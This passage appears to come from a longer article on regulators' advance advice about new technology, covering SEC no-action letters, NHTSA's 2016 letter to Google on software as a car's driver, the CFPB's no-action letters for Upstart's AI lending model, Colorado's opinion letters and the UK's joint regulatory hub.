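Disputes over Rule 14a-8 produced many letters, because a company that wants to leave out a shareholder proposal must notify the SEC and usually asked the staff to agree. *The Underground Rulification of the Ordinary* (2016), a law review article, argues that these letters gradually turned "ordinary business" from an open standard into a set of rules. Courts also turn standards into rules, but they give reasons and allow appeals. The article attributes "profound confusion" to the staff's limited explanations and the difficulty of appealing.

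Some of the letters were about AI. In January 2024 the staff refused to support Apple's plan to leave out a proposal from the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation, for a report on Apple's use of AI. Apple called the matter ordinary business, but the staff thought it went beyond that.

On 17 November 2025 Corporation Finance announced that it would stop answering most of these requests until the end of September 2026. *Shareholder Proposals* (2025), a post that reproduces the announcement, attributes the decision to a backlog after the long government shutdown and the large amount of existing guidance. The staff would still answer only requests about whether a proposal was a proper subject for shareholders under state law. In other cases, if a company stated without qualification that it had a reasonable basis for leaving the proposal out, the staff would reply that they did not object,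 relying on that statement alone and not on any judgement of their own.

The division ended both practices on 14 August 2026, in the SEC's *Updated Statement Regarding the Division of Corporation Finance's Role* (2026). It had received no requests of the kind it was still willing to answer. Companies must still give notice when they leave out a proposal, but they get no reply. The change has no end date. Mayer Brown's *SEC Announces Decision to Stop Responding to Rule 14a-8 No-Action Requests* (2026) notes that the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, had spoken well of the first season without answers.

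The argument from existing guidance is reasonable for disputes that come up every year, but weaker for new subjects, which few letters address. It also depends on past letters remaining useful, though nobody will now update them and the staff have often changed their minds about what counts as ordinary business.

The retreat covers only shareholder proposals. On the same day in November 2025, Trading and Markets answered a question from the Financial Services Institute about broker registration, and it issued at least two more letters that December. Its list has no subject category for AI. New technology can reach the staff late. They issued their first no-action letter on a digital token in 2019, about two years after the boom in token sales began. The letter answered TurnKey Jet, a charter-jet company that wanted, in effect, to turn gift cards into tokens. In another speech, published by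 the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, Peirce worried that the general guidance issued the same day as that letter would confuse anyone who didn't know securities law well, and that a wary company might drop its plans or take them abroad.

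## The 2016 letter telling Google that software can be a driver

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets safety standards for cars sold in the United States, and it wrote nearly all of them assuming that a person would be driving. On 12 November 2015 Google, which was developing a car with no steering wheel or pedals, asked how the standards applied to that car. The agency's chief counsel, Paul Hemmersbaugh, answered twelve weeks later in an interpretation letter. He gave much fuller reasons than the SEC's staff had given Country Business.

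Manufacturers certify that their own cars meet every applicable standard, and they do not need NHTSA's approval before selling them. NHTSA buys some of the cars and has laboratories test them. If a car fails, the manufacturer generally has to recall it. Google therefore had to decide for itself whether its car complied, and it first wanted to know how NHTSA interpreted the standards.

### Google's request

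Google (2015) described a car whose "self-driving system" of sensors and computers would do all the steering, braking and signalling on roads that Google had mapped in detail. Google had left out the usual controls because a passenger who used them might interfere with the system's decisions.

Federal regulations define a driver as the "occupant" who sits "immediately behind the steering control system". Google pointed out that in its car the steering control system was part of the computer, so nobody sat behind it. It suggested that NHTSA could either treat the rules that mention a driver as not applying to a car without a human driver, or treat the self-driving system as the driver. Where a standard mentioned the driver's seat only to identify a place in the car, Google proposed using the front left seat.

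Google also cited the agency's earlier letters. One standard prohibited the starter from working while a car was in gear, and Toyota had designed a hybrid whose petrol engine restarted automatically in any gear. In 1999 NHTSA told Toyota that the car violated the rule if read literally, but the rule's purpose did not require forbidding the design. It had been similarly flexible about electronic keys in 1997. Both times it later amended the standard to match.

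### Why the software counted as the driver

NHTSA (2016) chose the second reading. Hemmersbaugh reasoned that no passenger could meet the definition of a driver, because even someone who found the steering control system and sat behind it could not drive the car. If nobody in the car can drive it, he argued, "driver" is better applied to "whatever (as opposed to whoever) is doing the driving". In Google's car that was the self-driving system, which NHTSA classed as vehicle equipment.

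This fits what drivers do but not the whole definition, which requires a driver to be an "occupant". A computer built into a car is not an occupant in any ordinary sense. Hemmersbaugh did not discuss the word, though he said the agency would consider amending the definition. One advantage of his reading was that it kept the requirements that mention a driver, all of which Google's other suggestion would have removed. The manufacturer has to show how software can meet those requirements.

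Hemmersbaugh limited his interpretations to "the specific facts and circumstances set forth in Google's letter" and added that NHTSA could change or revoke them if new facts emerged. Google had told NHTSA that the interpretations would apply to other fully autonomous cars, including its competitors', "under identical or quite similar facts", and admitted that less careful manufacturers might try to use them.

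### What the reading settled and what it left open

Some of Google's questions were easy. Several standards mention the driver's side only to identify a door or pillar, and NHTSA let Google keep treating the left as the driver's side. The car did not need a driver's seat because its driver was software. The brake standard requires either a warning to the driver when the linings wear thin or a way to inspect them from outside, so Google could choose the inspection.

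The standard on controls and displays (No. 101) was harder to apply. It requires the driver to be able to operate certain controls and see certain warning lights. NHTSA agreed that the software could be the driver for both purposes, but it had no test for whether a warning was "visible" to software that receives it as data. Hemmersbaugh held that a manufacturer could not certify compliance with a standard unless NHTSA had some means of checking, so Google would need either an exemption or a new rule.

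The same problem came up with rear visibility (No. 111). NHTSA accepted that the software could receive the view behind the car through its sensors, but the standard measures parts of that view from the position of the driver's eyes, and the software has no eyes. The test for electronic stability control (No. 126), which brakes automatically to keep a car from skidding, has a machine turn the steering wheel through a set pattern, so it can't be run on a car without a steering wheel.

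The wording of other standards was an obstacle. NHTSA confirmed that none of them expressly requires a steering wheel. The lighting standard (No. 108) says that turn signals must switch themselves off when the wheel turns back. Google's car did this by tracking the position of the steering rack, the part that a steering wheel normally moves. Hemmersbaugh thought the agency would have wanted this if such cars had existed when it wrote the rule. But the standard also requires a "manually operated control" for cancelling the signal, and a headlamp switch that works by a movement of the driver's hand or foot.

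The clearest case was the brake standard (No. 135), which requires that the main brakes be "activated by means of a foot control". Hemmersbaugh noted that Google's software had "neither feet nor hands", so even if it was the driver and could stop the car as quickly as the standard requires, NHTSA would have to amend the standard. Until then, Google could apply for an exemption by showing that its design was equally safe. A related standard, meant to stop cars rolling away, requires only that the brake be "depressed" before the car leaves park. NHTSA thought this did not necessarily require a foot, but wanted to know more about how the software would apply the brake.

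### Reactions to the letter

The letter became news about a week after Hemmersbaugh signed it. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Rules Key to Driverless Car Future* (2016) called it the agency's most comprehensive account yet of the legal obstacles to fully autonomous cars. Transportation Secretary Anthony Foxx said the interpretation was significant, but that manufacturers still had to prove their vehicles met federal safety standards.

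John Simpson of Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, called the letter "outrageous". According to the group's *Feds to Google*, he cited Google's own report to California's vehicle department, which showed that the company's test cars had handed control back to a human 341 times in 424,331 miles, or about once every 1,244 miles. "Without a driver, who do you call when the robots fail?" he asked in the Los Angeles Times' *Who's the driver of that Google car?*. The Center for Auto Safety, another advocacy group, included an item titled "NHTSA's, Google's War on Drivers" in its file on the letter, *NHTSA Tells Google Computers can Qualify as Drivers*.

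Simpson's figures were a good reason to doubt that the cars were ready, but NHTSA had not said they were. In several footnotes, Hemmersbaugh suggested that Google reconsider its view that a pedal or steering wheel would never be needed. The letter also did not change state law, and California's draft rules at the time required a licensed driver who could take over. Simpson's question about who to call is harder to answer, because NHTSA had identified a driver for equipment standards, which does not settle who is liable after a crash. Nevins later considered that question for driverless cars.

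### NHTSA withdraws part of the letter

NHTSA began work on the standards themselves, but slowly. It asked for comments in 2018. Its *Removing Regulatory Barriers for Vehicles With Automated Driving Systems* (2019) separated standards that require a manual control, such as the one on brakes, from standards that only use one in their tests, such as the one on stability control. NHTSA considered six alternatives for the tests, including simulation, a pre-programmed test mode and testing a similar car that has human controls. It also stressed that the standards do not forbid self-driving technology in a car that keeps its wheel and pedals.

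Because of the letter, some manufacturers besides Google felt unable to certify vehicles that NHTSA could not test, while others went on certifying them. In December 2020 NHTSA (2020) withdrew the part of the letter that had caused this difficulty. The law requires a manufacturer to take "reasonable care" when it certifies a car, and since the early 1970s the agency had told manufacturers that they could rely on simulations or engineering analysis instead of its own tests. It now said that in the Google letter it had departed from this position without admitting it, and had ignored the manufacturers who relied on it.

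The agency described this as a return to its old view, but that is only partly right, because it conceded that it could generally have run the test itself in the earlier cases. For a car it cannot test, it would now examine the manufacturer's evidence and could still seek a recall.

The change made a large difference for stability control, because a manufacturer could now certify a car without a steering wheel if it had good evidence, such as simulations, that the system worked. The change did not affect the requirement for a brake pedal, because a car without one still violates the standard however well it stops.

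### New rules and an exemption

The 2020 notice did not withdraw the reading of "driver", but NHTSA has not written that reading into its regulations. When it revised its occupant protection standards in 2022, it changed the definition of the driver's seating position but not the definition of "driver", according to Hogan Lovells' *NHTSA issues occupant protection safety standards for automated driving system equipped vehicles*. NHTSA also defined a new term, "manually operated driving controls", and its recent proposals depend on whether a car has such controls.

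The standard on transmissions requires a display of the selected gear in view of the driver. In 2016 NHTSA agreed that the driver here was the software. NHTSA's *Modernization of FMVSS No. 102 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2026) proposes dropping the display for cars without manual controls, because no human is there to pick the wrong gear. This is close to the first reading Google suggested, under which rules about drivers would not apply. The proposal lists the agency's earlier steps from 2018 onwards and does not mention the Google letter.

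NHTSA proposed removing the brake-pedal requirement for such cars in June 2026, more than ten years after Google asked about it. The cars would still have to stop within the same distances. The agency later extended the comment period by 30 days. Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that manufacturers must meet the old requirement until a final rule takes effect.

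Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, took the other route Hemmersbaugh had pointed out to Google, which was to seek an exemption. On 30 July 2026 NHTSA exempted its car from parts of eight standards. Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation* (2026) describes this as the first such exemption for a passenger vehicle with no manual driving controls. The exemption lets Zoox deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years, but the company must keep reporting data. Zoox had been giving free rides in Las Vegas and San Francisco, and still needed state and local approval before it could charge for them, according to ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026).

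The table compares the obstacles in 2016 with the situation when NHTSA granted the exemption, according to the agency's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* and its notices.

| Standard | Obstacle in 2016 | Position at the end of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Controls and displays (101) | No test of what software can "see" or operate | Amendment planned |
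| Windscreen wipers (104) | Measurements start from the driver's seat | Amendment proposed; Zoox exempt from parts |
| Lights (108) | Hand or foot controls required | Amendment planned; Zoox exempt from parts |
| Rear visibility (111) | No test of sensor input | Amendment planned; Zoox exempt from parts |
| Stability control (126) | Test needs a steering wheel | 2020 notice allows other evidence; amendment planned |
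| Brakes (135) | Foot control required | Amendment proposed; Zoox exempt from parts |

### When a new rule is needed

Hemmersbaugh wrote that an interpretation may clarify a term or draw a more precise line, but may not change "the clear language of a provision", even if the agency thinks the change would be good policy. For example, no reading of "foot control" covers a car without a brake pedal, so only someone with the power to change the rule or grant an exemption can allow one.

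The limit is less clear elsewhere. In 2016 NHTSA thought it needed new rules before anyone could certify a car that the agency could not test, but four years later it decided a different interpretation was enough. It had also allowed Toyota's hybrid in 1999 although the car violated the literal wording of a standard, and it read "driver" to include a computer although the definition says "occupant". If purpose could outweigh wording in those cases, Google could fairly ask why it could not do so for the brakes.

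One possible answer is that removing the pedal takes away a passenger's means of stopping the car, and Hemmersbaugh's footnotes suggest that NHTSA had not decided whether this was safe. That decision involves choosing how much risk is acceptable, and critics such as Simpson can object to a proposed rule before the agency chooses. The public learned of Google's letter only after NHTSA had answered it. But Hemmersbaugh also recognised that rulemaking can be too slow for fast-changing technology, and the history of the brake standard supports his view.

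Rabbis who ruled on electricity had no legislature that could amend the list of 39 kinds of work, so they had to answer from the existing categories and from custom. Hemmersbaugh could tell Google that he lacked the power to answer through interpretation, and name the procedures that might provide an answer.

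## The no-action letter for Upstart's AI lending model

In 2017 Upstart, which runs an online lending platform, asked the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) about its lending software. Google had been able to describe the design of the car it asked NHTSA about, but Upstart expected its software to keep changing. The bureau, which enforces federal law on consumer finance, answered with its first no-action letter and renewed it in 2020. In June 2022 it ended the letter at the request of Upstart, which wanted to change its model without waiting for the bureau to review the changes.

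### Lending on the strength of a degree

Upstart's model estimates how likely an applicant is to default on a loan. In 2017 Upstart's partner, Cross River Bank, relied on the model to decide whom to lend to and at what rate. Lenders usually look at credit history, which many young people and recent immigrants lack. Upstart's *Request for a No-Action Letter* (2017) describes a model that also uses the applicant's college, degree and job.

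The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. The model did not use race as a variable, but American colleges differ greatly in their racial make-up, so a model that favours graduates of some colleges may in effect favour some racial groups.

The law firm Relman Colfax later tested the model. As Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) explains, a lender could break the law in two ways. It could treat people differently because of a protected characteristic or a close proxy for one, meaning a variable that predicts default only or mainly because it is correlated with that characteristic. It could also use a neutral-looking practice that has a "disparate impact", which lawyers assess in three steps:

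1. Does the model disproportionately harm a protected group?
2. Does it serve a legitimate business need?
3. If so, is there an alternative that harms the group less and still serves that need?

A lender can often pass the second step by showing that its model predicts defaults. The third step is harder with machine learning because a developer can train many versions of a model, and a slightly less accurate one may approve more Black applicants. Nobody had settled how much accuracy a lender must give up. Upstart (2020) later complained that regulators expected lenders to run statistical tests but had not set firm limits for the results.

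In 2017 Upstart accepted that the general principles of the law were "clear enough". It attributed the uncertainty to the "expected evolution" of its model and to possible changes in who applied for loans. The uncertainty had made it harder to raise capital and discouraged it from advertising more. But Upstart also told the bureau that it had no current plans to add variables.

### What the bureau promised in 2017

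The bureau had proposed a policy on no-action letters in October 2014 and completed it in February 2016, according to Banking Exchange's *CFPB grants first no-action letter*. The policy was meant for new products that could benefit consumers substantially but raised real legal doubts. Mondaq's *CFPB issues first no-action letter to online lender using alternative data* explains that the bureau would publish the letters it granted but not its refusals.

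In the letter, the CFPB (2017) told Upstart that the bureau's staff had "no present intention" to recommend action under ECOA over the model. The assurance lasted three years and covered the model only as Upstart had described it in its request and in a confidential compliance plan. Staff could withdraw it at any time, for example if Upstart altered any material feature of the product. Manatt's *New From the CFPB* points out that no other lender could rely on the letter, whereas third parties can rely on some SEC letters.

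Upstart promised to test the model regularly for unfair effects and share the results, along with the underlying data if the bureau asked for it. It agreed to compare the model's decisions with those of a model that used only traditional data, and to notify the bureau before new variables became eligible for use. It also promised not to claim that the bureau had endorsed its product.

The bureau did not decide whether a lender may consider an applicant's college, or which tests are enough to show that a model is fair. It said the letter did not interpret the law and that staff did not necessarily agree with Upstart's analysis. It also said it did not intend courts or other agencies to defer to the letter, so a state could still object to similar data. National Law Review's *Massachusetts AG settles student loan lender AI-based fair lending violations* describes a settlement with a different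 lender, whose model allegedly disadvantaged minority applicants by using the default rates of particular colleges.

### The results the bureau published

In 2019 the CFPB published some of Upstart's results in *An update on credit access and the Bureau's first No-Action Letter*. Upstart had compared its model with a hypothetical one that used traditional application and credit-file data and no machine learning. Upstart's model approved 27 percent more applicants, and the average interest rate on approved loans was 16 percent lower. The 16 percent is a relative reduction, and in its 2020 renewal application Upstart put the reduction for 2018 at 3.57 percentage points.

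Approvals rose by 23 to 29 percent across the racial, ethnic and sex groups in the test. The model approved people with credit scores between 620 and 660 about twice as often as the traditional model did, and people under 25 were 32 percent more likely to get a loan. Upstart also reported no differences for minority, female or older applicants large enough to require further analysis under its compliance plan.

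These results are weaker evidence than their publication by a government agency might suggest. Upstart ran the tests and the bureau did not repeat them. The two models differed in both their data and their method, so the comparison cannot show whether information about education helped anyone. The traditional model was also hypothetical, and a real competitor might have done better or worse.

The fairness test had another weakness. It measured whether Upstart's model produced larger gaps between groups than the traditional model did, so the result could look reassuring even if both models approved far fewer Black applicants than white ones.

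Upstart introduced the 27 percent figure on its blog with the words "According to the CFPB". The bureau had attributed the results to Upstart and written that it was not endorsing the company or its product.

### A Howard graduate and an NYU graduate

In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, a non-profit organisation, published its own test of Upstart. Its staff applied for dozens of loans in the name of an invented 24-year-old man who earned $50,000 as a financial analyst in New York. One of them told KPBS (2020) that they changed only his college. According to the center's *New report finds educational redlining penalizes borrowers who attended community colleges*, he would pay $3,499 more over five years if he had graduated from Howard, a historically Black university, than if he had graduated from New York University. The loan was for $30,000, according to BMCC's *Borrowing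 costs depend on college status, study finds*.

This is compatible with the results the bureau had published. A model can approve more people in every racial group than a traditional model would and still charge a Howard graduate more than an NYU graduate with the same job and income. But the test used one invented borrower, so it could not show how the model treated Black applicants overall.

A review published by Senator Warren's office identified a likely mechanism. Upstart's model used the average admission-test scores at an applicant's college, and minority students disproportionately attend colleges with lower averages.

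Upstart disputed the centre's findings but changed how it used education data. According to Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the company stopped grouping colleges by test scores and grouped them by their graduates' earnings instead. It also adjusted the figures for "minority-serving institutions", which it defined as colleges where at least 80 percent of students belong to one racial group. If graduates of such a college earn 10 percent more than the average for minority-serving colleges, the model treats the college as 10 percent above the average for all colleges. Upstart's definition differs from the federal ones, so some colleges that the government counts as minority-serving may get no adjustment.

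On 1 December 2020 Upstart agreed with the centre and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil-rights organisation, that Relman Colfax would test the model independently and publish reports.

### A stronger letter with more conditions

The bureau had renewed its no-action letter the day before. In its renewal application, Upstart reported nine major versions of the model since 2014, numerous minor ones, and more than 800 variables. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB issues new no-action letter to Upstart* (2020) sets out the terms of the new letter, which differed from the old one in several ways.

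| Point | 2017 letter | 2020 letter |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | Staff did not intend to recommend action | The bureau itself would not act while the letter was in force |
| Law covered | ECOA and its regulations | Also the bureau's power over unfair, deceptive or abusive practices |
| Changes to the model | Notice before new variables became eligible for use | Notice of all significant changes before Upstart made them |
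| Fairer alternatives | No published requirement | Upstart had to research less discriminatory models |
| Software | No published requirement | Access to the code used to carry out the testing plan |

The new conditions suited a changing product better because they gave the bureau regular technical reports as well as notice of changes. But the bureau would need enough staff and time to assess a significant change while Upstart still had a commercial reason to make it.

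### Why the letter ended

On 13 April 2022 Upstart told the bureau that it planned to add a significant number of new variables, and the bureau asked for more time to review them. On 27 May Upstart applied to shorten the letter's three-year term to end on 30 May, and on 8 June the bureau ended the letter. Upstart had arranged about 80,000 loans in total when it first wrote to the bureau, but the CFPB (2022) reported that its partner banks had made 1.3 million in 2021 alone.

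In its order, which Banking Dive quotes, the bureau says Upstart wanted to make "time-sensitive model changes" that a proper review would not allow. Reg Report's *Bureau terminates lending firm's 'no action letter' over fair lending laws* (2022) adds that Upstart expected to make more urgent revisions because credit markets were volatile.

Upstart gave the same reason in public, saying it needed to keep its models accurate as the economy changed. It also mentioned the bureau's changing priorities. Three days before Upstart applied, the bureau had replaced its innovation office and called its no-action programme ineffective.

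The changes to the model were probably the main cause. Both sides cited them, and Upstart had given notice almost six weeks before the bureau reorganised. The reorganisation may have made the decision easier, since Upstart had less reason to put up with delays for a letter the bureau seemed unlikely to renew.

The bureau also said the review would take so long because it would have to monitor the model more rigorously to keep the letter in force, as it feared the public would mistake the letter for an endorsement. Upstart had held a letter for almost five years when the bureau conceded that it "has not performed the analysis necessary to conclude" whether the model broke the law, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB issues order terminating Upstart no-action letter* (2022).

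Accounts differed on whether other companies could still apply. American Banker's *CFPB ends no-action letter with fintech lender Upstart Network* (2022) reported that the bureau would stop processing applications, but the bureau's press office told Consumer Finance Monitor that it was still accepting them. The bureau rescinded its no-action letter policy in September 2022 and issued a new one in January 2025, shortly before a change of administration.

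### Testing a model that had already changed

Relman Colfax faced the same difficulty as the bureau. It found that the approval rate for Black applicants was less than 90 percent of the rate for white applicants in the third quarter of 2021 and in the first quarter of 2022, when the no-action letter was still in force. These findings do not show that the 2019 results were wrong, because Relman Colfax compared the two groups directly, without using a traditional model as the standard, and tested a later version of Upstart's model.

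Such a gap is not illegal in itself, and Relman Colfax often finds one in other credit models. The firm then looked for a fairer alternative and found one that predicted defaults essentially as well. This alternative would have increased the number of accepted loans by an estimated 3.7 percent, though it might have reduced lenders' and investors' expected profit by 3.6 percent. Upstart updated its model before Relman Colfax finished its analysis, so there was no point in recommending the alternative.

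Upstart's head of government affairs, Nat Hoopes, said there had been "no finding of unfair discrimination". Matthew Bruckner, a law professor at Howard, credited Upstart with opening itself to scrutiny but thought the findings exposed a weakness in no-action letters. In National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*, he called for regulators to invest heavily in data scientists who could do such analyses.

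Relman Colfax recommended a testing procedure that Upstart could apply to each new version of its model. Upstart adopted nearly all of it but rejected the rule for deciding when a fairer model is accurate enough. Under that rule, a fairer model would be acceptable if its performance fell within the range expected of the existing model. Upstart preferred to compare the accuracy of the two models directly and argued that the proposed rule would make its predictions unacceptably worse. Relman Colfax conceded that a court might agree with Upstart. They ended their work in 2024 without settling the disagreement, which the bureau had not resolved in its two letters either.

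A regulator could rule on a procedure too, by stating which tests a lender must run before each update and which results would require a different model. Such a ruling could cover later versions without a review of each one, as long as the regulator checked that the lender ran the tests properly. But the regulator would first have to decide how much accuracy a lender must give up, a decision the no-action letter had let the bureau avoid. A new kind of data might also create risks that the tests were not designed to detect.

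A ruling's reasons can help people apply it to facts it does not mention. Hoffmann objected to electric light because of the glowing filament, so his followers could work out that an LED was different. The bureau gave Upstart no comparable explanation of which features of its model were acceptable, so neither Upstart nor another lender could use the letter to judge the next version.

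## Advance advice on AI in Colorado and the United Kingdom

The CFPB's letters gave Upstart no defence if a state or a borrower sued. By contrast, the Colorado Privacy Act of 2021, which covers what companies do with residents' personal data, lets the state's attorney general set up a system of opinion letters that businesses can use as a defence if they relied on them in good faith. In the United Kingdom, four regulators have answered questions about AI jointly but informally. Both schemes depend on companies choosing to ask, and in November 2026 the British regulators complained that some developers of AI agents had not come to them early enough.

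### A letter from the attorney general

Until January 2025, a business that broke the Privacy Act in a way it could fix got a warning and 60 days to fix it, so a company could guess what the law meant and correct any mistake later. Byte Back (2024), a privacy-law blog, explains that the legislature timed the opinion letters to coincide with the end of that grace period. The attorney general's office adopted the rules on 5 December 2024, and they took effect on 30 January 2025, according to WilmerHale's *Colorado AG Finalizes New Rules for CPA* (2024).

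Suppose a shop wants to count returning customers, without identifying them, using cameras with AI software that measures how people walk. According to Baker Botts' *Colorado Attorney General Proposes Privacy Act Rules* (2024), a biometric identifier is data that can uniquely identify a person and comes from processing their biological, physical or behavioural characteristics. A person's walk is a physical characteristic, and the measurements might identify someone even if the shop never tries. If the measurements count as biometric identifiers, the shop must tell customers before collecting them.

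The shop can ask the attorney general in writing. Under the draft rules of September 2024, anyone subject to the act could request a letter. They had to identify themselves, state the facts, ask specific questions and supply any legal analysis they wanted the office to consider. The office published the final rules with few changes to this process.

The draft requires a request to concern something the asker "in good faith specifically plans to undertake", which excludes general and hypothetical questions. WilmerHale adds that the asker's decision to go ahead must depend on the advice, so the shop cannot install the cameras first and then request a letter for reassurance.

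This restriction makes sense because nobody can rely on advice that comes after the act, and because a company under suspicion could otherwise ask for a letter to excuse what it had already done. But it excludes a shop that installed the same cameras last year and has only now noticed the problem. It also fits AI products awkwardly, because even if a major new version might count as a new plan, a developer that updates its model as often as Upstart did would have to keep writing to the attorney general.

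The attorney general does not have to answer. The rules set out factors for deciding whether to take a request, and the office can respond with interpretive guidance instead. This guidance is general, does not bind the attorney general and gives nobody a defence. But more people can ask for it, because the draft opened it to anyone the act affects "directly or indirectly", which would include the customers walking past the cameras.

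### What the letter protects

The office does not normally investigate the facts in a request, so the defence applies only if the requester described them accurately. If the shop's supplier turned out to be matching each customer's walk to the name on a payment card, the letter would give the shop no defence.

Baker Botts described the proposed letters as a "safe harbor from enforcement actions". This overstates the protection, since the other accounts describe a defence that a business can raise once the attorney general has brought a case. The business still has to go through the case and may have to show that it acted in good faith and told the whole truth. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2024), the attorney general's account of the draft, calls opinion letters "narrow" and "binding" and contrasts them with general guidance.

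Even so, the letter gives a business more protection than a no-action letter from the SEC's staff, which leaves private parties free to sue. Only the attorney general and the district attorneys, not private citizens, can enforce the Privacy Act. The statute provides a good faith defence without limiting it to the attorney general's cases, so a business could reasonably argue that a letter also protects it against a district attorney.

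### Publication and people who did not ask

The office publishes opinion letters on its website. The draft rules included a warning that a published letter might contain enough information to identify whoever requested it. According to Byte Back, the final rules replaced that warning with a promise to make the redactions that Colorado's open records law requires. Redaction will work well to hide the requester's identity when the practice is common, but competitors may recognise an unusual product from its description.

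Companies must assess the risks before they sell personal data or process sensitive data such as health information, and many that ask for advice would want to send this assessment with their request. The final rules also let the attorney general's staff read the assessment while keeping it confidential from the public, and the company does not give up any legal privilege in it.

The most unusual change in the final rules lets an opinion letter support a good faith defence for someone who was not its subject, if the attorney general "in its sole determination deems it appropriate". The draft said that third parties could not rely on a letter.

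Colorado's rule falls between the IRS's, which bars other taxpayers from citing a letter ruling as precedent, and the SEC's 2014 letter, which covered M&A brokers in general. A second shop with the same cameras has a defence only if the attorney general grants one. A posek who reads an earlier responsum decides for himself whether his case is similar enough, but in Colorado the attorney general makes that decision.

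A letter's usefulness to other shops depends on when the attorney general decides whether they can rely on it. If the attorney general stated in the letter that any shop using the same cameras in the same way could rely on it, a second shop could plan accordingly. If the attorney general decided only after accusing the second shop, the same official would be bringing the case and choosing whether the shop had a defence. The shop could also hardly have relied on a permission that did not exist when it bought the cameras.

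The extension also creates a risk for the public, because a mistake in an extended letter affects the customers of every shop that copies it, not just those of the shop that received it. Since the office takes the facts largely on trust, it has good reason to extend only letters whose conclusions depend on a few simple facts that other businesses can check against their own.

NAI (2024), a trade group for advertising technology companies, welcomed the scheme, telling the attorney general that opinion letters and guidance would produce better compliance than enforcement alone. But few businesses seem to have asked for letters. Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Privacy Act (CPA)*, the official web page on the act, listed no opinion letters in April 2026, more than a year after the process opened. The office is supposed to publish its letters, so this suggests it had issued few or none.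 The page is not a reliable record, however. It mentioned rulemaking in 2025 but still included the office's plan to propose its first rules "by the fall of 2022".

### Colorado's rules for automated decisions and chatbots

Colorado passed two further laws in 2026 that deal directly with AI. One covers technology that influences important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them or lend them money, and the other covers chatbots. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, a draft from August 2026, adds detail to both laws. The rules are planned to take effect on 1 January 2027.

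The draft bases the rules on five statutory provisions, which it describes as allowing the attorney general to implement, clarify and enforce the laws. None of them, as described, mentions opinion letters, but the Privacy Act expressly authorises the attorney general to create a process for issuing such letters, with a good faith defence. General rulemaking power might be enough for non-binding advice, but it is a less secure basis for a defence to conduct that would otherwise break the law.

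The draft rules already settle some likely questions. For example, a chatbot is not "accessible to the general public" if a company offers it only to its own workers, behind a login. If the haulage firm with the training agent operated in Colorado, it could tell from this definition that the agent was outside that category without writing to anyone, and every other employer could use the definition in the same way.

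The draft gives other answers as examples. When an automated system contributes to a decision that goes against someone, the company must explain the main reasons within 30 days. Under the draft, the company can do this by naming the applicant's credit score and length of employment, but not by saying that the decision followed "internal standards or policies". This helps a landlord whose software uses a few facts, but a lender with a model like Upstart's, which used more than 800 variables, would still have to work out which were the main reasons.

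The attorney general's office published a revised draft on 6 October. The office said in its cover letter that Attorney General Phil Weiser would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" and use appropriate discretion while companies adjusted. Crenshaw (2026) objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby. Crenshaw wrote that such a statement does not bind future enforcement decisions and leaves businesses with "nothing concrete to plan against" because it does not define "egregious".

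The Chamber wanted at least twelve months between publication of the final rules and the first obligations or, failing that, a grace period or staged deadlines. If the attorney general had no power to grant a binding delay, the Chamber asked the office to say so publicly and to write into the rules its policy on discretion and a chance to correct violations after a warning. Such a chance would restore something like the grace period the Privacy Act had until 2025.

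The Chamber has an obvious interest in delay, but its legal point is sound. The statement is even weaker than a no-action letter, which at least applies to facts someone has described. Weiser has also served the two consecutive terms Colorado allows, so a new attorney general will take office the same month the rules are due to take effect.

Another of the Chamber's complaints raises a question that an opinion letter could settle. The October draft presumes that an automated result influenced a decision if the result was about the person concerned, the decision-maker looked at it and the decision agreed with it. Crenshaw argues that this confuses correlation with causation, because a careful manager may look at a score and reach the same conclusion independently. That is true, but a rejected applicant cannot know what the manager was thinking, and the draft lets a company rebut the presumption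 with evidence such as an independent review of substantial information. An employer will want to know how much review is enough, and a promise of leniency for honest mistakes would not settle that. The employer could describe its procedure and ask for an opinion letter, and the answer would also help other employers with similar procedures.

### Joint answers from British regulators

A company with a new AI product in the United Kingdom may have to satisfy several regulators at once. For example, an AI agent that finds its user a loan is a matter for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). If it reads the user's emails to do so, it also concerns the Information Commission (ICO), which handles data protection. If it steers the user towards lenders who pay its developer, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) may take an interest. These three and Ofcom, the communications regulator, coordinate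 through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF).

In April 2024 the forum opened the AI and Digital Hub as a one-year pilot. Businesses could ask about an innovative AI or digital product if the question involved at least two of the four regulators and the product was likely to benefit consumers, businesses or the economy. The regulators gave a joint answer for free and published anonymised summaries so that others could learn from them. Businesses therefore didn't have to reconcile separate replies. Neither the SEC nor the CFPB could offer a joint answer, since each answered only for itself.

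The hub's answers are informal, so they give the asker no legal protection. The table compares them with the forms of advice in Colorado.

| Form of advice | Who can use it | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado opinion letter | A business with a definite plan; others if the attorney general agrees | A defence, if the facts were accurate |
| Colorado interpretive guidance | Anyone the Privacy Act affects | None |
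| Colorado's 2026 statement on discretion | Every business under the new AI rules | None |
| Answer from the UK hub | A business whose question involves at least two of the regulators | None |

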